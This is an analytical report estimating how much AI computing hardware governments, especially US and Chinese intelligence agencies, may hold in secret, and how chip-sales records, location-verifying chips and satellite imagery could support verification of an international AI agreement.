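LineShine's official figures provide a check on estimates made from scientific papers. In April, *Breaking the Training Barrier of Billion-Parameter Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) described the full machine as 20,480 nodes, each with two processors and a 64-bit peak of 120.6 teraflop/s, which implies a total of 2.47 exaflop/s. The official peak is 2.736 exaflop/s, from 22,680 nodes, so the estimate was 10 percent too low. Even the official number may not cover the whole machine, since Lockwood counts 23,552 nodes. This was an easy test, because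 LineShine's chief designer, Yutong Lu, co-wrote the paper.

The same paper describes another exascale computer that had attracted much less attention, the China New-generation Intelligent Supercomputer (CNIS). It has 5,632 nodes with eight accelerator chips each. At 32.7 teraflop/s per chip, its 64-bit peak is 1.47 exaflop/s. If it ran Linpack at 66 percent of peak, as Frontier does, it would score about 0.97 exaflop/s and rank sixth in the world.

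CNIS is better suited to AI than LineShine, the machine China chose to publicize. CNIS's chips are 14 times as fast at 16 bits as at 64 bits, while the ratio for LineShine's processors is four. The table gives speeds in exaflop/s. Its last column gives the number of Nvidia H100s with the same 16-bit peak, at 0.99 petaflop/s each.

| Machine | Best evidence of size | 64-bit peak | Linpack | 16-bit peak | Equivalent in H100s at 16 bits |
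|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OceanLight | Scientific paper | 1.5 | 1.22 (estimate) | 5.9 | 6,000 |
| Tianhe-3 | Rumor | 2.05 | 1.57 (rumored) | Unknown | Unknown |
| CNIS | Scientific paper | 1.47 | 0.97 (estimate) | 21 | 21,000 |
| LineShine | Official result | 2.74 | 2.198 | 11 | 11,000 |

LineShine was weaker on a second benchmark, HPL-MxP, which lets a machine do most of the work at low precision and then correct the answer. It came fourth with 7.92 exaflop/s, 3.6 times its Linpack speed. El Capitan, which it had beaten on Linpack, reached 16.7 exaflop/s, 9.2 times its own Linpack speed. TOP500 attributes LineShine's modest gain to its lack of GPUs or other low-precision accelerators.

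Accounts differ on whether LineShine can use 8-bit numbers, the basis of H100-equivalents. Dongarra (2026), in *Report On The Chinese LineShine System*, gives it a peak of 40.2 quintillion 8-bit integer operations per second, which would equal about 20,000 H100-equivalents. Lockwood wrote that it had no 8-bit support. He may have meant 8-bit floating-point numbers, which AI developers use for training and which don't appear in Dongarra's specifications.

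On either figure, LineShine is a small AI machine by current standards, with at most a fifth of the capacity that xAI's Colossus reportedly had in 2024. It draws 42.2 megawatts, enough to run about 30,000 H100s by the formula applied to NSA's buildings. Zhou and colleagues used it to train a neural network that models atomic forces, and reached 1.2 exaflop/s at 32 bits, only 24 percent of LineShine's peak. They reached 36 percent of peak on CNIS.

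China's unlisted machines therefore matter far more to a ranking of scientific computers than to a count of AI hardware. Adding OceanLight, Tianhe-3 and CNIS at their estimated speeds would raise the combined Linpack speed of the November 2026 list by nearly a fifth. OceanLight and CNIS together have a peak 16-bit speed equal to that of only about 27,000 H100s.

### Why China submitted it

The most specific explanation is that LineShine's builders received no government funding and so felt free to submit it. People Dongarra met in China told him this, according to a New York Times report that Lockwood quotes. Nobody at the Hamburg conference said who had paid instead. The claim is surprising because LineShine is at a national center. But the center's director, Lu, also runs the national center in Guangzhou, according to Shenzhen Government Online (2026), and The Next Platform places the unlisted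 Xingyi in that city. If that is right, Lu has one listed machine and one unlisted machine, as would be expected if funding determined which machines were submitted.

Lockwood also heard that the designers had to fight Chinese officials for permission. Both accounts could be true, since private money would have helped the designers make their case. But a machine that needed official permission was at least partly under state control. LineShine's ownership matters more than its funding for a count of state-held compute.

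Others interpret the submission as a message to Washington. Jimmy Goodrich, of the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation, told Reuters that China hoped to convince the world that export controls were useless. Addison Snell, head of the research firm Intersect360, was surprised that China wanted recognition for the machine. The Shenzhen center had little to lose from the publicity, because it had been on the Entity List since 2021 and the default American policy was already to refuse licenses to supply it.

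Its designers have not said who made the processors or in which factory, although Jon Peddie Research has attributed the chip to Huawei, according to Tom's Hardware's *China tops the Top500 with a CPU-only supercomputer, ending El Capitan's reign*.

TOP500 (2026) noted in November that "No other big system from China was reported". If China had decided to return to the ranking in general, more machines should have followed LineShine. Their absence favors an explanation specific to LineShine, such as its funding, over a change of national policy, though five months is a short time to judge.

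### Machines whose users do not publish

Scientists have strong reasons to reveal the size of the computers they use. The Gordon Bell Prize, the main award for supercomputing research, recognizes large and fast calculations, so entrants state how many processors they used and what share of the machine's peak performance they reached. Dongarra counted 14 entries based on LineShine for 2026. Papers have continued to appear since LineShine was listed. In September, *CerebroSim* (2026), about a simulation of the human brain, reported a count of 22,680 nodes.

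Codebreakers gain nothing by publishing, so the lack of papers about a Chinese codebreaking computer is almost no evidence that none exists. Nor can anyone estimate China's codebreaking computing power from the unlisted machines that outsiders have found, because they found those machines through researchers who publish, and a codebreaking machine has no such users.

The papers also don't show what else a machine is used for. A civilian calculation on OceanLight shows that the computer exists and has at least a certain speed, but the army could be using it on other days. The sanctions notices address military use, but don't specify how much of any machine the military uses.

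Neither scientific papers nor sanctions notices would reveal a separate machine for signals intelligence. LineShine's 42.2 megawatts is about two-thirds of the power available to the computers at NSA's Utah site, so an intelligence agency could house a machine that large in one complex. If Chinese codebreakers had such a machine, built from the same Sunway processors as OceanLight, a sanctions notice might name its maker without indicating that the machine existed.

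## Chip sales as a ceiling on what can be hidden

An agency that publishes nothing still has to get its AI chips from someone, and few companies make them. Most of those companies report their revenue every quarter, so an analyst can estimate how much computing power they have sold in total and subtract what the known owners hold:

remainder = total sold − holdings of known owners

The remainder includes any AI chips that a government has secretly bought from these companies. It also includes the chips of every ordinary buyer that nobody has counted separately, so it is a ceiling on secret holdings, not an estimate of them.

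Epoch AI publishes the two datasets used in this calculation, AI Chip Sales and AI Chip Owners. A sales total includes chips whose destinations aren't publicly known, which Epoch's retired GPU Clusters dataset left out.

### From revenue to chips

For Nvidia, the largest seller, Epoch AI starts with the revenue from AI computing hardware that the company reports each quarter. It uses Nvidia's comments to investors to split that revenue among chip models, then divides each model's share by an estimated price. In the quarter ending in January 2025, Nvidia sold $11 billion of Blackwell chips. Epoch AI puts their price at $33,000 to $42,000 each, which gives 260,000 to 330,000 chips, or about 650,000 to 830,000 H100-equivalents.

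The price is uncertain because Nvidia sells some chips alone and others inside complete servers, and large customers negotiate discounts. Epoch AI therefore runs a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly picks a plausible value for each uncertain number and recalculates the result. Epoch AI uses the middle result as its estimate and the spread as its error range. In its *AI Chip Sales*, the top of most 90 percent ranges is about twice the bottom.

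The other makers disclose less. The table gives sales figures for the last quarter of 2025, from Voronoi's *Ranked*, and the main evidence Epoch AI uses for each maker.

| Maker | Sales in H100-equivalents | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2,960,000 | Reported revenue and estimated prices |
| Google | 976,000 | Revenue of its supplier Broadcom and estimated prices |
| AMD | 226,000 | Partly disclosed revenue and estimated prices |
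| Amazon | 221,000 | A company disclosure, known data centers and analysts' estimates |
| Huawei | 132,000 | Analysts' estimates |

Nvidia's statements provide a check on the largest number. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) and 3 million Blackwells outside China. Epoch AI's model gave 4.3 million and 2.54 million. Those figures are close for estimates made from accounts and press reports, though the one for Blackwells, the newer and more powerful chips, is about 15 percent too low.

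Google's chips are harder to count, because until 2026 Google was their only owner and it doesn't publish volumes. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) works from the accounts of Broadcom, which oversees the chips' production. Broadcom earned about $20 billion from AI semiconductors in 2025. Roughly $13 billion of that came from custom chips, including about $12 billion that was probably from Google. To get a price per chip, the paper estimates what each generation costs to make and adds Broadcom's profit margin.

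The result depends heavily on which chip generation Google was buying at the time. In January 2026, revised assumptions about this raised the estimated number of Google chips by only 5 percent but their estimated computing power by 36 percent.

### The world total and its growth

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's cumulative stock of AI chips at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. The estimate came out on January 8, 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), and used Nvidia's results only up to October 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) credits Google with about 5 million, or roughly a quarter of the world's stock, which implies a total of about 20 million at the end of 2025.

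Sales growth has slowed since the first rush to buy H100s. The computing power sold per quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, as Epoch AI reported in October 2026. Signs of a further slowdown aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had recorded no revenue from its next chip, Rubin, by July. Google's supply has risen faster than the market. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Broadcom's shipments of Google chips in the third quarter of 2026 at 2 million H100-equivalents, twice the previous quarter's.

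Those rates are for new sales. Epoch AI estimates that the total stock tripled in 2025, and Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* gives a 2.6-fold rise over the latest year measured. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* gives an older figure of 3.3-fold growth a year since 2022.

Multiplying the 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 by 2.6 gives a rough total of 52 million for the end of 2026. Quarterly sales give a similar figure. If they started at 4.5 million at the end of 2025 and grew 2.5-fold over the year, they would add 33 million, for a total of 53 million. However, both estimates are extrapolations from largely the same data. The older rate would give 66 million, which now looks too high.

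### Subtracting the known owners

The subtraction works best for the end of 2025, because Epoch AI has published estimates for most large owners at that date. It estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 percent of the world's stock, up from 63 percent in early 2024.

To estimate how many Nvidia chips each of the five companies owns, Epoch AI starts with Nvidia's statements to investors that its largest customers provide about half of its data-center revenue. It divides that revenue using estimates from Bloomberg analysts and the research firm Omdia, then checks the result against what the companies spend on buildings and equipment. For 2025, it attributes 21 percent of Nvidia's data-center revenue to Microsoft, 13 percent to Meta, 9 percent each to Amazon and Google, and 7 to 8 percent to Oracle. Large buyers pay 5 to 10 percent less per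 server, so Epoch AI credits them with 3 to 6 percent more chips per dollar than the average customer.

Even Nvidia has to estimate who ends up with its chips, because it sells many of them to server makers and distributors. It bases these estimates on purchase orders, product specifications and its own sales data.

Epoch AI can measure some other owners' computing power more directly. CoreWeave, the largest neocloud (a newer cloud company that specializes in AI), discloses the power capacity of its data centers. For xAI, Epoch AI uses the capacity of the company's two big sites near Memphis. Chinese buyers have about 400,000 H100-equivalents in officially purchased Nvidia chips and about 710,000 in Huawei chips.

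| | H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|
| World total | 20.0 million |
| Five American companies | −14.2 million |
| Chinese buyers, through official channels | −1.1 million |
| CoreWeave, including chips not yet installed | −0.85 million |
| xAI | −0.55 million |
| Tesla (September 2025) | −0.12 million |
| Remainder | 3.2 million |

An error in the count of Google's own chips would hardly change the remainder. If Google has a million more than Epoch AI estimates, the world total and Google's holdings both rise by a million, and the remainder stays the same. The same is true of Amazon's and Huawei's chips. The remainder depends mainly on how many chips Nvidia has sold and what fraction the five companies bought.

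Let *N* be the computing power of all the chips Nvidia has sold, *h* the five companies' share of it, and *K* the Nvidia chips of the other known owners, about 1.9 million H100-equivalents. Ignoring the small number of AMD chips that went elsewhere, the remainder is

*R* = *N* × (1 − *h*) − *K*

If Nvidia's share of the stock equals its share of sales in late 2025, about two-thirds, *N* is 13 million. Epoch AI puts *h* at around 60 percent. The remainder is then 3.3 million, almost the same as in the table.

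Suppose that *N* could be wrong by 15 percent, the size of the error for Blackwell chips, and that *h* could be anywhere from 55 to 65 percent. The remainder is then about 2 million to 5 million H100-equivalents. This is a rough range based on assumed errors, and Epoch AI has not published it. Even the top of this range is no larger than Google's holdings, so a secret American stock as large as Google's would require nearly every unidentified buyer in the world to be secretly buying for the US government.

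### Who could own the rest

Epoch AI puts the chip owners it can't separate into a category called "Other". It lists neoclouds, "sovereign AI" projects, companies that buy their own chips, and scientific organizations such as the US national laboratories. It does not name intelligence agencies, but it also says it has no complete breakdown of the category, so the omission is not evidence that they own no chips.

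The ordinary buyers could account for most of the remainder. CoreWeave has cited an outside estimate that it is larger than the next 15 American and European neoclouds combined. If so, those 15 have at most 850,000 H100-equivalents between them.

Nvidia uses the term "sovereign AI" for computing projects that governments outside the United States support to build up their domestic AI industries. These projects provided 15 percent of Nvidia's data-center revenue in 2025. The world's stock of AI computing power grew by about 13 million H100-equivalents that year. If Nvidia supplied two-thirds of that growth, 15 percent of its share would be about 1.3 million. Companies, rather than governments, own most of this hardware. Nvidia has said the customers are mainly in Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom.

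Many of the companies that run sovereign projects are neoclouds, so the two groups overlap heavily and their totals can't simply be added. Together they probably have between 1.3 million and 2.2 million.

The remainder also includes El Capitan, a well-known government machine with about 44,500 AMD chips of a type that Epoch AI assigns to "Other". Each chip is about as fast as an H100 at 8 bits, so El Capitan makes up a little over 1 percent of the remainder.

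Some of the chips sold aren't running yet. Nvidia records a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, often a server maker, and the final owner may not switch the chips on for weeks or months. In late 2025, customers other than the five large companies were buying about 460,000 H100-equivalents a month from Nvidia. If the typical delay were one month, about that much computing power would be in warehouses, trucks and half-finished data centers.

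### Smuggled chips

Smuggled chips are the best test of how much can be hidden in the remainder. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but smugglers have supplied Chinese buyers with many of them. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had reached China this way by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3 percent of the world's stock and a fifth of the remainder.

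Epoch AI estimated that number in two ways. The first starts from indictments and press investigations, which describe about 282,000 H100-equivalents of diverted or missing chips, half of them from a single American case against employees of the server maker Supermicro. Epoch AI then allows for false allegations and assumes that investigators detect between 10 and 80 percent of smuggling, which gives a median of about 530,000. The second multiplies the number of dealers in China's gray market by the number of chips each sells in a year, which gives about 700,000. Reporters for the Wall Street Journal and the New York Times had found roughly 70 to 100 such dealers in 2024.

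The agreement is only limited evidence for the estimate, because the top of each route's range is about nine or ten times the bottom. The combined estimate is higher than an earlier estimate of 452,000 by an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, though each is well within the other's range.

Trade records provide some separate evidence of chip smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the mismatch consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

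These chips were discovered through prosecutions, news reporting and customs data, not by subtracting known owners' chips from total sales. Hundreds of thousands of H100-equivalents could sit in the unattributed remainder without making the totals look wrong. A government that quietly buys chips at home leaves none of that evidence, because it breaks no export law, doesn't need a gray market, and moves no purchases across a border.

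At the Colossus price of $35,000 each, 660,000 H100-equivalents would cost the NSA $23 billion, probably more than the American cryptologic program receives in a year. The chip accounts leave room for a secret stock of that size, but the agency's budget makes one very unlikely. For American agencies, money is therefore a tighter limit than chip sales.

### Why the remainder is no ceiling for China

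Epoch AI's "China" category covers companies based in mainland China and doesn't separate state-owned companies, the army or the intelligence services from private buyers. If a Chinese agency has officially imported Nvidia chips or bought Huawei's, those chips are among the 1.1 million H100-equivalents already subtracted as a known holding. The ceiling for Chinese agencies is therefore the whole category plus the smuggled chips, or about 1.8 million H100-equivalents.

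That ceiling is also less reliable than the one for American agencies. Epoch AI can't calculate Huawei's output from revenue, so it relies on analysts' estimates, which vary widely. For 2025, the research firm SemiAnalysis projected that Huawei would produce about 805,000 AI chips, while the US Commerce Department put the number at 200,000. The department may have counted only chips made entirely in China, which would exclude those containing parts Huawei had obtained from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC.

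Epoch AI's sales data also has gaps in its coverage of smaller Chinese chipmakers. The first version left out Cambricon, which was added later. The data still does not include processors like those in OceanLight and LineShine, and a maker that supplied only the army might never appear in a company report.

A newer Epoch AI dataset uses customs records and estimates of domestic production. Drawing on it, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72 percent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. The Chinese figure, which includes chips made in China, is nearly twice the share of just over 5 percent that Chinese companies officially owned at the end of 2025. Adding the smuggled chips raises the official share to about 9 percent, which may explain most of the gap. But the two estimates cover different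 periods and use different methods, and a chip's location reveals no more than its owner's nationality about whether that owner is a government.

### What the ceiling misses elsewhere

Rented capacity is the biggest omission for American agencies. Subtracting Amazon's holdings from chip sales also removes the chips in its classified cloud regions, so an agency could double its AI computing power by renting from Amazon without changing the remainder. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) announced a dataset of chip users, but it covers five AI developers and no government agencies.

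The accounts also exclude most of the hardware that an agency would buy specifically to break codes, including custom chips like WindsorGreen's and the rewirable chips that French intelligence reportedly used. They omit ordinary server processors too, like those in GCHQ's sorting clusters.

Epoch AI also leaves out some hardware that can run AI. It excludes gaming chips and sets sales of the L40, a cheaper Nvidia data-center chip, to zero, although one analyst forecast L40 sales of $2 billion to $3 billion in 2023. It also excludes the chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves, but those matter less here because their owners are known.

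The data begins in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for the others. Nvidia started shipping the A100, the H100's predecessor, in June 2020, so an agency could have bought A100s for a year and a half before the count began. This makes little difference to the total, because an A100 has only about a third of the computing power of an H100. If an agency bought 10,000 A100s in 2021, the count would omit about 3,200 H100-equivalents.

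The size of the market is a bigger problem for anyone looking for a secret stock. Epoch AI's model fell about 460,000 Blackwell chips short of Nvidia's own figure, while the computing halls in Utah and at Fort Meade could power 52,000 at most. The error, in one of the best-documented parts of the data, was nearly nine times as large as the stock an analyst might be trying to find. A better estimate of Nvidia's sales wouldn't solve this, because the analyst would also need to identify nearly every small buyer.

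The problem gets worse as the market grows. If the unidentified buyers still hold 16 percent of the world's stock at the end of 2026, they will have about 8 million H100-equivalents, up from 3.2 million a year earlier. They may have more, since Nvidia told investors that customers outside its top five led its growth in the quarter ending in January 2026. At the current rate of growth, chipmakers sell about 130,000 H100-equivalents a day, which is as many as the two NSA sites could power.

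## How large hidden capacity may be and what that does to a baseline

Chip sales figures are consistent with millions of hidden H100-equivalents, far more than American intelligence agencies could have paid for or housed. A tighter estimate has to combine site power, budgets and cloud contracts. No agency or research group has published such an estimate, so the range below is original, and several of its inputs are assumptions. It covers only hardware that can train or run AI models, so it excludes custom codebreaking chips.

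### A range for the United States

The estimate for machines that the agencies own starts with the 125 megawatts available to computers at NSA's Utah and Fort Meade sites. The low case assumes that a tenth of that power runs 9,000 H100s, and the high case assumes that all of it runs 89,000. Storage, ordinary servers and codebreaking machines must use much of the power, so the high case is realistic only if sites that outsiders can't measure, such as Oak Ridge, make up the difference. Both cases assume H100s because the agencies were short of newer Blackwell chips in May 2026.

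The conversion from power to chips looks about right. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 103,000 H100-equivalents on about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, and 1.74 million on 1.9 gigawatts two years later. At the older ratio, 125 megawatts would run 64,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 115,000 at the newer one.

The agencies could also have afforded the high case. At the Colossus price of $35,000 each, 89,000 H100s would cost $3.1 billion. Spread over three years, that is about 6 percent of the cryptologic program's estimated budget.

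The evidence doesn't favor any particular point between 9,000 and 89,000. The middle figure, 28,000, is their geometric mean, so it is about three times the low case and about a third of the high case.

Outsiders can estimate the capacity reserved in classified clouds only from dollar amounts. At its $10 billion ceiling, NSA's contract with Amazon would cover 46,000 H100s for ten years. If only a tenth of that money went to AI chips, as in the low case, it would cover 4,600.

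The high case assumes the whole ceiling is spent on AI chips and adds two sums from 2026. The $800 million that the administration was redirecting to computing is worth about 23,000 H100-equivalents, and $1 billion of NSA's reported spending on testing AI models would rent 46,000 H100s for a year. The total is 115,000 H100-equivalents, and the geometric mean of the low and high cases is 23,000.

The high case may be too high because the three sums may overlap, but it also leaves out HPE's contract with NSA and the cloud contract that serves all the intelligence agencies. NSA's testing budget is reportedly "billions" of dollars, and each extra billion spent on reserved chips would add 46,000 chips.

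Announced capacity gets a separate line because nobody has built it yet. The low case is about 250,000 H100-equivalents, from the 100,000 classified GPUs that Amazon and Nvidia plan to install. The high case is about 900,000, which the two classified regions would get if Amazon divided its planned 1.3 gigawatts equally among its Top Secret, Secret and GovCloud regions.

The high case also assumes that Congress approves the spy agencies' $9 billion request and that the agencies spend it on other chips. That money also has to cover power and cooling, so the price of a whole data center is a better guide than the price of chips. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of Amazon's New Carlisle site at $35 billion for roughly 700,000 H100-equivalents, or $50,000 each. At that price, $9 billion would buy 180,000 H100-equivalents, bringing the high-case total to about 1.1 million.

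| H100-equivalents usable for AI, United States, late 2026 | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines the agencies own | 9,000 | 28,000 | 89,000 |
| Capacity reserved in classified clouds | 4,600 | 23,000 | 115,000 |
| Both, rounded | 14,000 | 50,000 | 200,000 |
| Announced for classified use but not built | 250,000 | No estimate | 1.1 million |

The range from 14,000 to 200,000 is not a statistical interval, and the middle figure could easily be wrong by a factor of four in either direction. Even the high case is only about a third of the 615,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) used at the end of 2025. SpaceXAI was the smallest of the five developers in Epoch AI's dataset.

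The high case could be too low if a quarter of the cryptologic budget has been going to AI hardware. Three years of spending at that rate would buy 360,000 H100-equivalents. But the shortage that officials described in May 2026 makes a stock that large unlikely.

### China, Russia and others

The American range depends on documents that few other governments publish, such as construction budgets that list megawatts, as well as on a leaked intelligence budget and contracts that losing bidders challenged in public. There are no comparable sources for China's intelligence services. Chip sales and smuggling estimates give a ceiling of about 1.8 million H100-equivalents, but that is the estimated total for all Chinese buyers, and no evidence sets a minimum for the agencies. A range from zero to 1.8 million would not show how much of that total the agencies own.

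The choice of unit also matters more for China. Epoch AI found that China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips but only about 10 percent of the computing power, because it relies more on slower chips, according to a Taiwanese news report by 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. A declaration that listed only chip counts would nearly double China's apparent share.

Russia's hidden capacity is even harder to estimate, because Epoch AI's list of chip owners has no Russian category and none of the leaked or declassified papers gives the size of a Russian machine.

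Spending gives a loose upper limit, but no minimum, for the intelligence computing capacity of two American allies. British intelligence could rent roughly 6,000 H100s if its Amazon contract paid for nothing else. The technical budget of France's DGSE, about €150 million a year, would buy around 5,000 H100-equivalents annually if the agency spent it all on computing and none on interception.

### The undercount against three baselines

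Let *H* be the hidden capacity and *D* the capacity that is declared or openly known. The undercount is

*u* = *H* / (*D* + *H*)

The result depends mostly on what *D* includes. The narrowest baseline is the AI hardware that the US government openly owns. No source gives a total for this. El Capitan has about 44,500 H100-equivalents. Pilz and colleagues found 850,000 in American clusters in March 2025. If the worldwide public share of 15 percent applied to those clusters, public bodies, including universities, had about 130,000. A round 100,000 is a reasonable working figure for the baseline, though new machines may have raised the total since.

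The second baseline is all AI capacity in the United States. Bogaart and colleagues report that the country holds 72 percent of the world stock, which would be 37 million of about 52 million H100-equivalents. The true number may be nearer 40 million, because 何 reports that the American share of new capacity rose to 78 percent in the first half of 2026. The third baseline is the world stock.

| Baseline | Size in H100-equivalents | Hidden share if 14,000 | If 50,000 | If 200,000 |
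|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI machines the US government openly owns | 100,000, plus the hidden stock | 12% | 33% | 67% |
| All AI capacity in the United States | 37 million | 0.04% | 0.14% | 0.54% |
| World stock | 52 million | 0.03% | 0.10% | 0.38% |

The same 200,000 H100-equivalents are two-thirds of the first total and less than half a percent of the third. Ignoring them would distort a comparison of what governments hold but would barely affect a forecast of the AI industry's growth.

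The first row is sensitive to both of its inputs. If the government openly owns 200,000 H100-equivalents instead of 100,000, the middle case falls from 33 to 20 percent. If state-held compute means only what the government owns, the rented chips no longer count, and the middle case is 22 percent (28,000 / 128,000).

In the other two rows, the totals already count most of the hidden machines without identifying their owners. The world total comes from chip sales, so it includes chips the NSA bought, whatever name was on the order. The national figure comes largely from customs records, which work well here because nearly all advanced AI chips go through packaging plants in Taiwan. Both the 37 million and the 52 million therefore already include secret American clusters, and an analyst who adds an estimate for them counts them twice. The formula still works if *D* is the total minus *H*.

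An undercount of a third would badly distort a limit on state-held compute. Suppose governments agreed to grow their holdings by no more than 10 percent above what they declared. A government that declared 100,000 H100-equivalents and hid another 50,000 would already have five times the 10,000 it was allowed to add.

The form of the limit also affects what a government would want to declare. If the limit is a percentage of the declared baseline, declaring more at the start raises the limit, so a government has a reason to reveal its secret machines or even exaggerate. If the limit is the same fixed number for every country, revealing secret machines only uses up the allowance.

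### A shrinking share, and one training run

World capacity grew 2.6-fold in the latest year that Li measured. If a hidden stock stays the same size while the world total *T* grows by a factor *g* each year, its share after *n* years is

*H* / (*T* × *g*^*n*)

Fifty thousand H100-equivalents were 0.25 percent of the world stock at the end of 2025 and are about 0.10 percent a year later. If the world stock keeps growing at the same rate, they will be 0.04 percent at the end of 2027 and 0.014 percent at the end of 2028. Agencies would have to multiply their hardware by 2.6 every year to keep their share. If Amazon installs all 100,000 of its classified GPUs by the end of 2028 and the agencies reserve every one, the hidden stock will grow sixfold in two years, but its share will still fall slightly, to 0.09 percent.

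The number of operations a training run needs, however, doesn't depend on how many chips other people own. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a treaty that would prohibit any training run of more than 10^24 operations. They calculate that 100,000 H100-equivalents would reach that limit in just under three hours, assuming each chip performs 10^15 useful operations per second, about half of an H100's 8-bit peak.

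At that speed, the middle American case of 50,000 would reach the limit in under six hours, and the low case of 14,000 in about 20 hours. Scher and colleagues list the training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, at about 4 × 10^24 operations. The middle case could repeat that training in less than a day.

Matching the biggest companies would be much harder. The largest run in an undated summary by Epoch AI is Grok 4, at 5 × 10^26 operations. The table shows how long each case would take, first at the speed Scher and colleagues assume and then at a more cautious 40 percent of the 16-bit peak.

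| Hidden stock | 10^24 operations | Grok 4, optimistic speed | Grok 4, cautious speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14,000 | 20 hours | 14 months | Nearly 3 years |
| 50,000 | 6 hours | 4 months | 10 months |
| 200,000 | 1.4 hours | 1 month | 2.5 months |

The frontier has probably moved since then, because training runs for the largest language models have grown about fivefold a year. The table also assumes that an agency could use all its chips at once. They would be in several places, some would be needed for daily work, and training across distant sites is less efficient. A secret American project to overtake the leading companies is therefore implausible with the hardware estimated here, though that hardware could easily support a secret run above a low treaty limit.

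Some proposals would limit the speed of a cluster as well as the size of a run. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight sets of proposals, two of which would ban clusters faster than 10^19 or 10^20 FLOP/s. If those limits refer to 8-bit arithmetic, they correspond to about 5,000 and 50,000 H100s. If all the chips were in one cluster, the low American case would exceed the first limit and the middle case would be right at the second.

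### Sales records and chips that report their location

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of an AI agreement into three tasks: monitoring chips in known facilities, making sure new chips go to such facilities, and finding undeclared existing chips. They conclude that the search for undeclared chips is the first task to fail as the forbidden amount of computing gets smaller. Using Epoch AI's ownership data, they estimate that roughly a million chips have no traceable owner. (They write "chips", but their totals match Epoch AI's H100-equivalents.) That is 11 times the high case for machines that American agencies own, so the estimate does little to narrow the range.

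Scher and colleagues expect sales records to do better. Under their draft treaty, governments would collect several years of records from chip designers, server makers and distributors, then compare them with the clusters that owners declare. They argue that even classified programs "will likely have sourced their chips through traceable channels".

American agencies' purchases of AI chips are probably traceable. The spy agencies' $9 billion request was largely for Nvidia's commercial hardware, and NSA's recent contracts are with HPE and Amazon. But it's possible that no one will trace these purchases. The record may end with a server maker or contractor, though American investigators could demand records from each successive company.

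Foreign inspectors would see less, since Scher and colleagues suggest that they could check limited samples of the sales data instead of complete records. If one record in a thousand led to a secret cluster, an inspector who drew 100 at random would have only about a 10 percent chance of picking such a record, and would then have to notice that the buyer was a front.

Sales records for AI chips also miss custom codebreaking hardware, but that omission doesn't matter in a count of AI computing. Rented chips are more of a problem, because the records correctly list Amazon as the buyer but don't show who rents the chips. The draft treaty addresses this by regulating facilities as well as owners. Any cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents would have to be in a monitored facility, whoever owned or rented it. This would cover a classified cloud region, provided its operator let the monitors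 in.

In an earlier paper, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) also favor tracking chips, which they consider more reliable than searching for secret data centers. They argue that such data centers may be hard to detect and that distributed training will let many small sites work as one. Chips also come from a narrow supply chain, which makes them easier to monitor.

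One proposal for tracking chips is to have inspectors visit data centers, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. Another is to have each new chip prove its location by answering signals from servers around the world, since the delay limits how far away it can be. A chip that answers within one millisecond is at most 62 miles from the server. The main weakness of the second method is that someone who extracts a chip's secret key can make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

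Air-gapped clusters can't respond to remote location checks, so the checks wouldn't work on Amazon's Top Secret regions or, presumably, an agency's own machines. *The Closing Window* (2026) proposes chips that stop working unless they confirm their location. An intelligence agency couldn't use them on an isolated network, so it would probably insist on an exemption, and exempt chips would be ideal for a secret cluster.

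Even a rule with exemptions could improve on the present situation. The manufacturer would know how many exempt chips it had made, and that number would be a far tighter upper limit than a remainder of several million. The hidden stock would then consist of those chips and whatever agencies had bought before the rule took effect. If the rule allowed few exemptions, the stock could hardly grow, and its share would shrink as calculated above.

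*The Closing Window* also recommends selling fewer chips directly to small buyers and steering those buyers toward cloud services, so that chips stay in a few large data centers that governments can track. This would make chips easier to find but would not reveal which ones an intelligence agency had reserved, because that information would be in the cloud company's contracts.

### Looking for buildings

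Satellites are good at finding large data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which an automated image classifier found every data center above 10 megawatts (enough to power about 10,000 H100-equivalents) and missed all four below that size. They attribute the difference to cooling. A 10-megawatt cluster fits into about 2,000 square meters but needs cooling towers or large chillers. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones, so a tower next to a small building stands out.

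A cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same kind of air-cooled chillers as a hospital or hotel, and a cluster of 100 fits in a 12-meter shipping container. An agency willing to accept slower connections between sites could divide 28,000 H100-equivalents, the middle case for owned machines, among 28 ordinary-looking buildings.

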